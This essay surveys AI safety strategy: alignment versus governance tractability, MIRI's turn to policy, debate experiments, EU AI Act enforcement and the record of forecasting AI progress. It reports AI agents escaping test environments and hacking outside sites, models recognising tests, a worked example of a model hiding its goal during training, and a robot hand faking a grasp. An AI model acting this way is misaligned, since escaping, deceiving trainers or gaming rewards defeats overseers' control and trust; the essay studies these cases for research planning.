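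Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks alignment is probably more tractable than some other risks from AI. To some extent, enough researchers working very hard could solve the technical problem, though it might take a very large number of them. Garfinkel compares this with instability, such as a greater danger of war, and with what he calls "bad attractor states", conditions that societies tend to slide into and cannot easily leave. Preventing some of these might take stable international institutions far stronger than any that have ever existed, and there might be structural barriers that no amount of research or insight could overcome.

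Garfinkel also thinks these other risks matter more, relative to alignment, the more gradually AI improves. If progress is gradual, the more important problems may therefore be the less tractable ones. He finds it at least plausible that researchers should focus on a sudden leap in AI abilities, even if one is not very likely, because their work could make more difference in that scenario. The idea makes him uncomfortable, and he would like to see more work on how tractable each risk is. His discomfort is reasonable, because choosing a scenario for its tractability could be another case of the streetlight effect.

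He compares alignment with the most ambitious aims of governance. Many people in governance want something smaller, such as a duty to report accidents or to let outsiders test a model. Governments already impose similar duties on drug and aircraft makers. So governance may well be easier than alignment if the aim is a reporting rule, and harder if the aim is a lasting peace between states competing over AI. How much governance is needed also depends partly on how hard alignment is.

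### What governance adds if alignment is easy, costly or impossible

Allan Dafoe led research on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he published a research agenda for the field in 2018. He sorted views about the difficulty of alignment by how much safety would add to the resources needed to develop a system, whether money, time or whatever else matters most. If alignment is easy, developers can reliably prevent a catastrophe with an extra 1 to 10%. If it is of medium difficulty, safety adds perhaps 10 to 100%. If it is hard or nearly impossible, safety takes more resources than the whole development, and the task resembles landing on the Moon without ever having made a test launch. He also listed "We don't know" as an answer.

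Within the medium range, people disagree about whether developers will do what safety requires. Developers may already have good reasons to, as companies that build bridges do. They may gain those reasons after a few accidents lead to lawsuits, lost customers and regulation, provided that recoverable accidents come before an unrecoverable one. People may also muddle through with imperfect incentives, as they have so far with nuclear weapons. Or profit, rivalry and overconfidence may lead developers to neglect safety. Dafoe thought this last outcome most likely if there is no warning accident and safety depends heavily on having enough time. For example, developers might easily make a finished system safe given two years, but have almost no chance if they had to use it immediately.

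Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) describes a similar range of three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than they are, so they must not build it.

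| Difficulty of alignment | Extra cost of safety (Dafoe) | Closest scenario (Anthropic) | What governance adds to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% of development cost | Optimistic | Little |
| Medium | 10–100% | Intermediate | Time, and standards that bind competitors |
| Hard or near impossible | More than 100% | Pessimistic | A halt |

If alignment is easy, governance adds little to it, because most companies will accept a small burden without being forced to. Some will not, which is how Casper and colleagues explain many recent incidents. Anthropic expects that the main dangers in this case will be misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries, and that it may turn its own efforts towards helping policymakers deal with them. Someone who believes that alignment is easy could therefore have a strong reason to work on governance, in order to reduce these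 other dangers rather than to improve alignment.

In the medium case, governance and technical work depend on each other. A company that spends 50% more to make its system safe may lose to a rival that doesn't. A standard that binds both companies removes this disadvantage, and a delay could give them the two years in Dafoe's example. But officials cannot write a useful standard until researchers know what makes a system safe, and a delay achieves little if nobody uses it for safety work.

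If alignment is nearly impossible, governance can do the most good by stopping the development of very advanced AI. Anthropic says its role would then be to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and to sound the alarm. In a slightly less pessimistic case, Anthropic would support halting AI development while people work on safety. Technical work still has some value in these cases, because governments are unlikely to give up a very profitable technology because of a theoretical argument, and a series of serious but failed attempts at alignment would be better evidence. Christiano wanted early proof that alignment was impossible, if it was, for much the same reason.

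Anthropic warns that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until developers have built very powerful systems, so nobody can simply wait to find out which is real. Its staff's views have ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic. The company also has a commercial interest in the intermediate scenario, where its research would make the most difference and it would have a reason to keep building advanced models. Someone who is unsure how difficult alignment is has reason to favour work that helps in more than one scenario, such as tests of whether a model is deceiving its developers. These tests would help engineers improve a system and help governments decide whether to stop it.

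### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI changed its priorities as its leaders became more pessimistic. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations. MIRI says that in 2017 its leaders began to worry that AI smarter than humans might arrive fairly soon, and it started a second research programme that relied much more on engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 MIRI put policy first, aiming to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better.

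In a strategy update at the start of 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two reasons for pursuing policy work. MIRI had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its efforts to explain the danger to the public had gone better than it expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they anticipated. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Bourgon also took part in a US Senate forum on AI, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday was. Even so, MIRI called policy efforts like its own "very unlikely to save us", and chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

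This decision was not a judgement against agent foundations. The programme that Soares said had largely failed was the 2017 one. MIRI kept most of that research private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was too hard or the approach was poor. One MIRI employee, speaking personally, later described the agent foundations research as a clear success for its time. The policy goal also fits the argument that foundational problems must come first, because the halt is meant to last until people have the understanding they now lack. Someone who accepts that argument, and then comes to expect advanced AI within a few years, can choose policy without changing their mind about anything else.

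The choice depends heavily on whether one expects alignment to be solved in time. In the discussion of the update, a MIRI staff member was comfortable assuming that nobody would solve it in time, but would have been much less enthusiastic about government intervention without that assumption. Another participant warned that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard, and researchers then made progress or appeared to, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings about AI.

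In a footnote to the same document, MIRI published an objection from Lisa Thiergart, a colleague who had helped with the update. Thiergart agreed that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term, but thought that research was what it did best in the longer term. Thiergart wanted it to do technical work that regulators could use, such as finding ways to measure whether an AI system meets a safety standard. Thiergart thought that government advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies mainly lacked strong technical arguments for why AI was risky, and that public campaigns based on philosophical arguments would not supply them. Thiergart also thought that influencing the companies and building agreement among researchers were more promising than seeking substantial regulatory success within one to three years.

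Almost three years later, the European Union has a law it can enforce against the developers of the most advanced models. That is more regulation than Thiergart's forecast might suggest, but no group of governments has agreed to the halt that MIRI wants. MIRI has also moved some way towards Thiergart's position. In 2024 it started a programme on technical AI governance, and its researchers now study, for example, how inspectors could verify what advanced chips are doing.

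A commenter on the update disputed MIRI's pessimism about research. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Their failure would then be weak evidence that the problem is too hard. In the late nineteenth century, physicists searched for the ether for decades because they assumed absolute rest existed. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never completed the theory. The commenter thought alignment might similarly look hopeless until somebody dropped a mistaken assumption, and wanted more people to develop their own approaches.

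The estimate of 10 to 20 people matters more than the story about physics, which is one success chosen in hindsight. If the estimate is roughly right, the tractability of foundational research is still mostly unknown. MIRI's departure has also made the research more neglected, and one more person at an agent foundations organisation would increase its staff by more than 10%. But finishing this research in time may require a halt, or at least a long delay, and MIRI can reasonably answer that it is working towards one.

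In 2026 MIRI is mainly a policy and communications organisation. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million during the year, including about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly into governance. Most of the rest was for running the organisation. It still supported a small amount of alignment research. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These gifts and a fundraiser in December 2025 roughly tripled its reserves.

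MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early. It also works on an "off switch", the legal and technical means for governments to stop dangerous AI projects if they later decide to. An off switch is a useful compromise for people who are unsure how hard alignment is, because governments can prepare it without first agreeing that a halt is necessary. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo of statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures, which it offers as evidence that China is willing to cooperate on governing AI. Members of the US Congress have told MIRI that Yudkowsky and Soares's book influenced their thinking. At the end of 2025 MIRI thought it was too early to tell how much of this would lead to action.

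### Experiments on people

Social scientists can also work on alignment itself. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, made this case in their 2019 essay "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists". Developers planned to train AI systems by asking people what they wanted. The result would depend on the quality of the answers, but people have limited knowledge, biases and moral beliefs that they would find inconsistent on reflection. Irving and Askell argued that researchers would have to run experiments to find out which ways of asking lead to good answers.

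Their main example was debate between AI models, which is useful only if honest arguments tend to persuade the human judge. In 2019 language models were too weak to argue well, so Irving and Askell suggested using people in place of the models, which meant a psychologist could run the experiment without any machine learning. Two experts would debate a question in front of a judge who did not know the subject, and researchers would see how often the judge reached the right answer. They could also test whether some people are much better judges than others, and whether training helps.

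In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates in which each side gave only one argument, and found that they did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University tested debates that went back and forth. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage that only the debaters had read. The judge saw their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Other judges instead talked to a single expert, who argued for the correct answer half the time. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to an expert.

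The causes of the mistakes are also encouraging for debate. In 46% of the wrong decisions after a debate, the honest debater had made an error, which should happen less often as debaters become more skilled. With a single expert, 52% of the wrong decisions happened because the expert hid the relevant evidence, which more skilled experts should do better. This matters because future AI systems may argue much better than people do.

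The experiment was easier than the real problem in some ways. Each question had a known right answer, and the debaters could quote from a text that settled it. People may want an AI system's advice on questions that no text settles, such as whether a new economic policy is wise. The experiment also tested only whether judges recognise true answers, and a training method that rewards winning debates could still have other faults. Even so, it measured a human judge's ability to choose the better-supported answer, which the mathematical arguments for debate rely on.

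This kind of research makes the division between technical work and social science less useful for choosing a career. A person trained in psychology might contribute more to alignment by studying judges than by learning to train neural networks, and the experiments cost little. Social scientists could also help with questions about strategy. Wei Dai's warning about solving visible problems depends on whether leaders would delay a product while a known fault remained. Historians and economists could study how often companies in other industries have delayed products for this reason, and what made them do it.

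### War and concentrated power

Better alignment would also make an AI system more reliable for a user planning a war or a coup, so some people argue that no amount of research will solve certain problems. People lack a method for alignment, but two governments in an arms race may know which agreement would make both safer and still fail to sign it, because neither trusts the other or because one expects to win.

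A superintelligent system that served a consensus of all countries could prevent anyone from using AI in a war, but governments would first have to reach that consensus, decide who would build the system and trust the builders not to change it secretly. They would need to solve much of the political problem before the technical solution could help.

Research can still remove particular obstacles. If a government refuses to sign an agreement only because it cannot check whether the other side is complying, hardware that verifies compliance may persuade it to sign. Critch rated research on accountability highly for a similar reason. But such tools do not help when a government does not want an agreement or a ruler wants to keep power.

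These problems are a reason to include politics in any plan for making AI go well. They are a weaker reason for a particular person to go into governance, because that person may also be unable to solve a problem that research cannot solve. Garfinkel's doubts about tractability apply most strongly here. The kind of work matters too, because someone who is good at studying the causes of arms races at a university may have little to offer in the negotiations governments use to end them.

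### Rules adopted and risk reduced in 2026

Recent events in Europe provide some evidence about how tractable governance is. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

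These powers show that governments can pass binding rules for the most advanced AI, including AI from companies based elsewhere. The rules will reduce risk only if they cover the dangerous activity, the regulator learns about violations, companies change what they do, and those changes work.

The first real test came from two incidents in the summer of 2026. AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. The requests to developers of the most advanced models cover matters such as security, including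 whether a model can break out of the environment it runs in.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both models escaped during tests. Some lawyers think it does not apply, although people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that as of 6 December the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission might open formal investigations in December or January. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover harm that a model causes before its release, as happened in these incidents.

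The regulator may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. In the two summer incidents, the companies disclosed what had happened. A regulator that relies on such disclosures will have trouble overseeing a company that doesn't make them.

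The size of the fine limits its effect too, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a company has worldwide sales of $30 billion a year and spends $10 billion on developing a model. The largest fine is then

0.03 × $30 billion = $0.9 billion, or 9% of the development cost

If making the model safe costs 5% of the development cost, or $0.5 billion, a company that cares only about money will pay it when the alternative is a certain fine. If the chance of the fine is only one in three, the expected fine is $0.3 billion, which is less than the cost of safety, so the company won't pay. If safety costs 50%, or $5 billion, even a certain fine is much too small to change the company's decision. The fine on its own works best in Dafoe's easy case, where companies need the least persuasion.

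Losing access to the European market would be a stronger threat. If a quarter of the company's sales are in the EU, a year's exclusion would put $7.5 billion at risk. Technical research would also help. If it reduced the cost of safety from 50% to 5% of development costs, a fine that companies could previously ignore would begin to influence them.

Companies may also change their behaviour before anyone fines them. Developers had to comply with the rules for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies signed its code of practice and are following it, and that its AI Office discussed their methods with them. This may have prevented some harm, but it did not prevent the summer's incidents. OpenAI paused some of its development in August and September, before the formal requests arrived, so it is hard to know how much the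 law contributed to the pause.

Governments can also postpone a rule after adopting it. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. But someone who had spent years working on the high-risk rules would still be waiting for them to apply, even after seeing them adopted.

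International agreements are at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree with other countries during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

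No country has yet agreed to the compact, and its four aims differ greatly in difficulty. Governments could require incident reports and independent checks using existing methods. The first aim, keeping AI under control, is roughly the problem of alignment and monitoring, which researchers have not solved. Governments could therefore agree to it without anyone knowing how to achieve it. The UK AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

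Technical research has a similar gap between output and effect, since a published safety method protects nobody until a developer uses it. To find out whether the European rules reduce risk, independent testers could try to get AI agents out of the companies' test environments, both now and after the Commission has acted. If the agents escape less often the second time because of changes companies made to meet the Commission's requirements, that would be much better evidence for governance than the number of rules adopted. The testers would need technical skill and access to the models, so this evaluation would be a job for technical safety researchers.

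## How well can anyone predict what future AI will be like?

A test like this one measures current AI systems, but most safety researchers hope to protect people from later ones. Their choice of problem therefore depends on two kinds of forecast. The first is when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing a scientist's job. The second is how developers will build and train the system, and how people will use it.

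Research priorities often depend more on what form AI takes than on when it arrives. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that AI will be able to do a scientist's job in 2032. Ana expects a language model that writes out its reasoning in English before it acts, and Ben expects a system that reasons in long lists of numbers that nobody can read. Ana has good reason to fund methods for checking written reasoning, while Ben should think they are almost useless. But forecasters have studied timing much more than form, probably because a date or a test score is easier to define and check.

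### The record on timing

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers. The average of these curves reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. This shortened the expected wait from 37 years to about 24. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by only one year.

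The answers depended heavily on the wording. The 50% point was 17 years away when respondents were given a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they were given a year and asked for the probability. When they were asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

The averages also contradicted each other. Respondents expected machines to do every task by 2047, but not to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until 2050. Different people answered the two questions, so each person's own forecasts may have been consistent.

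Two years later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is sooner than the survey's date, but the panel's question was also easier, because substantial help was enough.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores predictions that 169 people made in a 2022 tournament. Some were subject experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures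 of AI progress, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

The forecasters did not underestimate progress in every technology, since they expected the cost of green hydrogen to fall faster than it did. But individual forecasters did no better than someone who simply assumed that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue, partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. Their accuracy on these short-term questions was also almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk, so it does not show whose long-term warnings to trust.

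Predictions of AI test scores have improved since 2021. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict results on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best AI system scored about 7%. They predicted 52% by 2025, which he found surprisingly high, but a Google model scored 50.3% in 2022. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt 2022) discusses the lessons of that miss. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for mid-2023, and he later compared them with the results in *AI forecasting two years in*. The results on MATH and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predicted ranges, close to the middle.

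Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a larger group of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, on their predictions of where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When forecasters answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning research (RE-Bench; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
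| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The mathematics forecast was less bold than it looks, because a new OpenAI model, o3, soon raised the starting score to 24%. Even so, the group did well on most tests, but it did worse on what people would do with AI. Besides the revenue error, the median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. A model could earn a high rating by inventing a truly new threat, which many forecasters had argued AI would struggle to do, or by giving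 meaningful help to people with only basic training, which they wrongly expected AI would not manage.

The newest forecasts show the same difficulty in keeping up with AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of an expert panel held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was about the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model could complete with 80% success. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, which was already most of the progress the median expert had expected for the year.

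The same experts thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 80% likely to arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, gave a median date of 2050. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms about nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Many different kinds of machine could meet this definition. They could also meet the milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. During 2026, the forecast date for this milestone moved slightly earlier. Such definitions are useful for forecasting dates but cannot help Ana and Ben decide which safety methods to fund.

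AI systems may soon make better forecasts than people. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best models were about level with top human forecasters, while *FutureEval Spring Results* found professionals still ahead. The FutureEval contest included questions such as the average price of petrol in the United States in April. Forecasters can study decades of petrol prices to answer that question, but they have no similar record to help them predict what form future AI will take.

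### Why past progress is a poor guide to form

AI researchers have changed their main methods only a few times, and humans are the only example of the general intelligence that many developers are aiming for. With so few cases, nobody can say how often to expect a change or how large it will be.

In machine translation, such a change made most of the work on phrase-based systems obsolete. Engineers had built these complicated systems to translate phrase by phrase, with many features designed by hand. Neural networks that learned from examples replaced them, and researchers later replaced those specialised networks with general language models that needed only a little extra training. A forecaster could have accurately predicted how much translation quality would improve and still have advised researchers to study a kind of system that was about to disappear.

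New abilities can also appear when developers make the same kind of system larger. Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to translate, and its smallest versions translated very badly. Its score on a standard measure of translation quality rose from about 5 for a version with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about 25 for one with 400 million.

Longer training can have a similar effect. In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on artificial logic and arithmetic problems. After 1,000 steps the networks answered every training example correctly but almost no new ones. After about 100,000 steps they suddenly began to improve on new examples, and by a million steps they were nearly perfect. Someone who stopped the experiment at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the networks could only memorise.

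### Steinhardt's three anchors

Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, asked how anyone could predict systems that may differ so much from present ones. He recommended reasoning from several "anchors", things similar enough to future AI to base predictions on:

- Current AI systems are the obvious starting point, but they give no warning of abilities that appear only at a larger scale.
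- Humans can do things that AI cannot yet do, so they suggest which abilities may come next. The danger is that people will assume AI resembles them in other ways too.
- Thought experiments, such as asking what a perfect optimiser would do, can reveal problems that no existing system has. Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories is an example. But they ignore most of what researchers know about real neural networks, such as that they change smoothly during training and that people can study their insides.

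Early thought experiments involved one AI system far ahead of all other technology. Steinhardt considered this an important error, and expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. The difference affects research priorities because people can use one system to check another only if they have several of comparable strength.

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt weighted several guides to future AI, giving current systems 4, complex systems such as brains, economies and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2 and humans 0.3. He thought most people overlooked complex systems, and he considered it indefensible to rely almost entirely on either current systems or thought experiments. A reader replied that general weights mean little, because future AI will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. That seems right. Another reader thought the comparison with humans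 had led to better predictions than its critics had made, since it suggested that successful AI would use networks loosely like a brain and need a long education. But such networks can badly misidentify a picture after tiny changes that people can't see.

Steinhardt's most detailed thought experiment, in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, is about a model with a hidden goal. Suppose that a model values long answers but its trainers reward short ones. It gains 1 point by its own standard from a long answer and 0.2 from a short one. Training lasts 100 rounds, and people then use the model for 1,000 more. If it gives a long answer in the first round, training changes it, and it gives short answers from then on. If it gives short answers throughout training, nothing changes it, and it can give long ones after release. With these invented figures, the totals by its original standard are

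long answer at once: 1 + 1,099 × 0.2 = 220.8

short answers until release: 100 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 1 = 1,020

A model that planned ahead would therefore behave well in training and change its behaviour after release. Steinhardt expected something similar to this story, but with many details different. A model may never acquire such a goal, and most agents, including humans, do not maximise any fixed score. The exercise made him more interested in studying what happens inside models and whether they develop drives like hunger or curiosity.

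Steinhardt compared predicting future AI to predicting the behavior of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago by piling up uranium. A pile of 56 layers would do nothing, but one of 57, left alone, would kill everyone nearby. Fermi knew this in advance because he had both a theory and careful measurements. Steinhardt thought AI researchers had neither, and he wanted to combine thought experiments with well-chosen practical experiments.

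Part of his prediction has come true. He expected models to learn to plan long-term and to understand their surroundings, including their own training, because both abilities are useful for many tasks. In 2026, Claude 4.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of knowing when they were being tested. A model needs this kind of knowledge to behave differently after release, though having it does not show that the model has a hidden goal. In *Misalignments and RL Failure Modes in the Early Stage of Superintelligence*, Yang, Yan and Wang describe deceptive behaviour more generally as emerging in advanced models and becoming harder to detect in advance.

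A reader of Steinhardt's series complained that he gave no evidence that thought experiments predict sudden changes better than data do. Models' awareness of tests is some evidence that thought experiments can at least reveal a problem early. But people remember successful thought experiments more easily than failed ones, and nobody has taken a complete set and counted how many were right.

His expectations about mathematics are easier to compare with results. In June 2023, in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, he extended recent rates of progress to describe the language models he expected in 2030. He expected them to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. He thought mathematics suited AI because computers can check proofs. As a nearer milestone, he cited the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median forecast for an AI gold medal at the International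 Mathematical Olympiad was 2028. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, about three years earlier than forecast. The Olympiad is a contest for school students, so this result does not directly test his prediction about professionals.

The same essay also predicts that more than a million copies of a model will work at once and pool what they learn, and that models will train on unfamiliar material such as network traffic and brain scans. These details matter more for safety research than the date of a medal. Outsiders will have trouble scoring them because the leading companies publish little about how they train their models.

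### What happened to three older research agendas

Since 2014, the leading AI systems have changed from programs for narrow tasks to language models that can use a computer. Three well-known safety agendas written before that change show how much early work can remain relevant after it.

| Agenda | What it assumed about future AI | What language models overturned | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
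| Agent foundations (2014) | Designers would understand and specify how the system reasons and what it aims at | Developers train networks without writing down their goals | Accepting correction; trusting AI-built successors |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | An agent would learn by trial and error from a reward its designers chose | Models learn a great deal from text before they receive any reward | Cheating on rewards; supervising hard tasks; unfamiliar conditions |
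| Learning from human feedback (2017) | People could judge behaviour by watching short samples | Work moved from games and simulated robots to language | The training method itself |

MIRI's researchers believed that designers needed a theory of reasoning before they could build a powerful system safely, but developers have since built powerful systems without one. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* accepts that modern engineers train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to understand minds. It argues that people still need a science of artificial minds to align AI smarter than themselves. On this view, agent foundations researchers were wrong about how developers would build AI but may still be right that building it safely requires a theory of reasoning.

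MIRI worked on the problem of agents that design their own successors. Such agents were a distant prospect in 2014, but the problem has become more practical now that AI companies plan for AI systems to help align the next generation. These plans rely more on training and supervision than on the proofs MIRI studied. MIRI had also begun to adapt before language models became dominant, with its 2016 agenda on systems that learn from data.

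*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain five problems. The robot might cause side effects, such as knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cheat on its reward by hiding a mess instead of cleaning it. Its owners might lack the time to check all its work. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning, or fail in a building unlike the one where it trained.

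The socket problem changed most. A language model is trained on text about electricity, so it does not need to put a mop in a socket to learn that doing so is dangerous. Cheating on rewards remained a problem because developers still train advanced models partly by trial and error. Side effects also remained a problem, as GPT-6.1 Astra's risky use of outside tools showed.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the 2016 agenda's list for large models, with help from two contributors to that agenda, Steinhardt and John Schulman. It grouped the problems into withstanding hazards, detecting them, steering AI systems, and reducing the dangers of deployment. So practical agendas needed revision too, but their supporters could revise them within a few years.

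Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the 2017 method. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a second network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to language by replacing the clips with written answers. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

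The method transferred so easily because it assumed only that a person could tell which of two results was better. That assumption is now its main weakness. In an early experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. An advanced model can produce work whose faults are harder to see. Debate and similar methods are attempts to help people judge such work.

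In all three agendas, the descriptions of problems held up better than the assumptions about how AI would learn. Christiano's bet on "prosaic" AI also looks good in hindsight, because developers got much further by scaling up known methods. But these agendas are famous partly because some of their ideas held up, so a fair test would start from everything that safety researchers proposed between 2014 and 2017, including the projects that nobody cites any more.

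### The case for planning on present methods

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that developers will keep building AI with the current approach for the foreseeable future, and do not try to cover every form that AI might take. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want safeguards that companies could add to existing systems at short notice. They accept that more theoretical methods might offer stronger guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time.

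Their main evidence is the record of the current approach. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, and they cite an analysis that found no technical barrier to continuing at that rate until 2030. They also cite research showing that computing power predicts average performance across many tests fairly well, even if particular abilities appear suddenly. A rival approach would have to overcome a large lead in expertise and investment, and they see none that is mature.

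They separately assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general ability will not jump if developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because AI might speed up research. But if each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, researchers can test their safeguards on it and find faulty assumptions before the next one arrives. They can also plan for the next few models and leave much more powerful systems for later.

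Steinhardt partly agrees. In his overview of the series, *More Is Different for AI*, he argues that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future systems, even though he expects future systems to differ in important ways.

Shah and colleagues say that if they were wrong and progress stalled, their research would lose much of its relevance, but the danger would also be less pressing. If they were wrong because a new approach replaced the current one, they would have to fundamentally rethink many of their plans.

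However, the form of AI could change a great deal without breaking their assumption, because they define the current approach very broadly. It includes any system that gains its abilities through learning and search, with growing amounts of computing power and data and more efficient algorithms. Their examples are the program that mastered the board game Go in 2016 and large language models. The shift from the first to the second made safety researchers revise their agendas, but it doesn't count as a change of approach under this definition.

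A safeguard can also weaken while AI's abilities improve smoothly. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable safeguard. So Ana and Ben's disagreement about written reasoning could matter even if nobody invents a new approach to AI.

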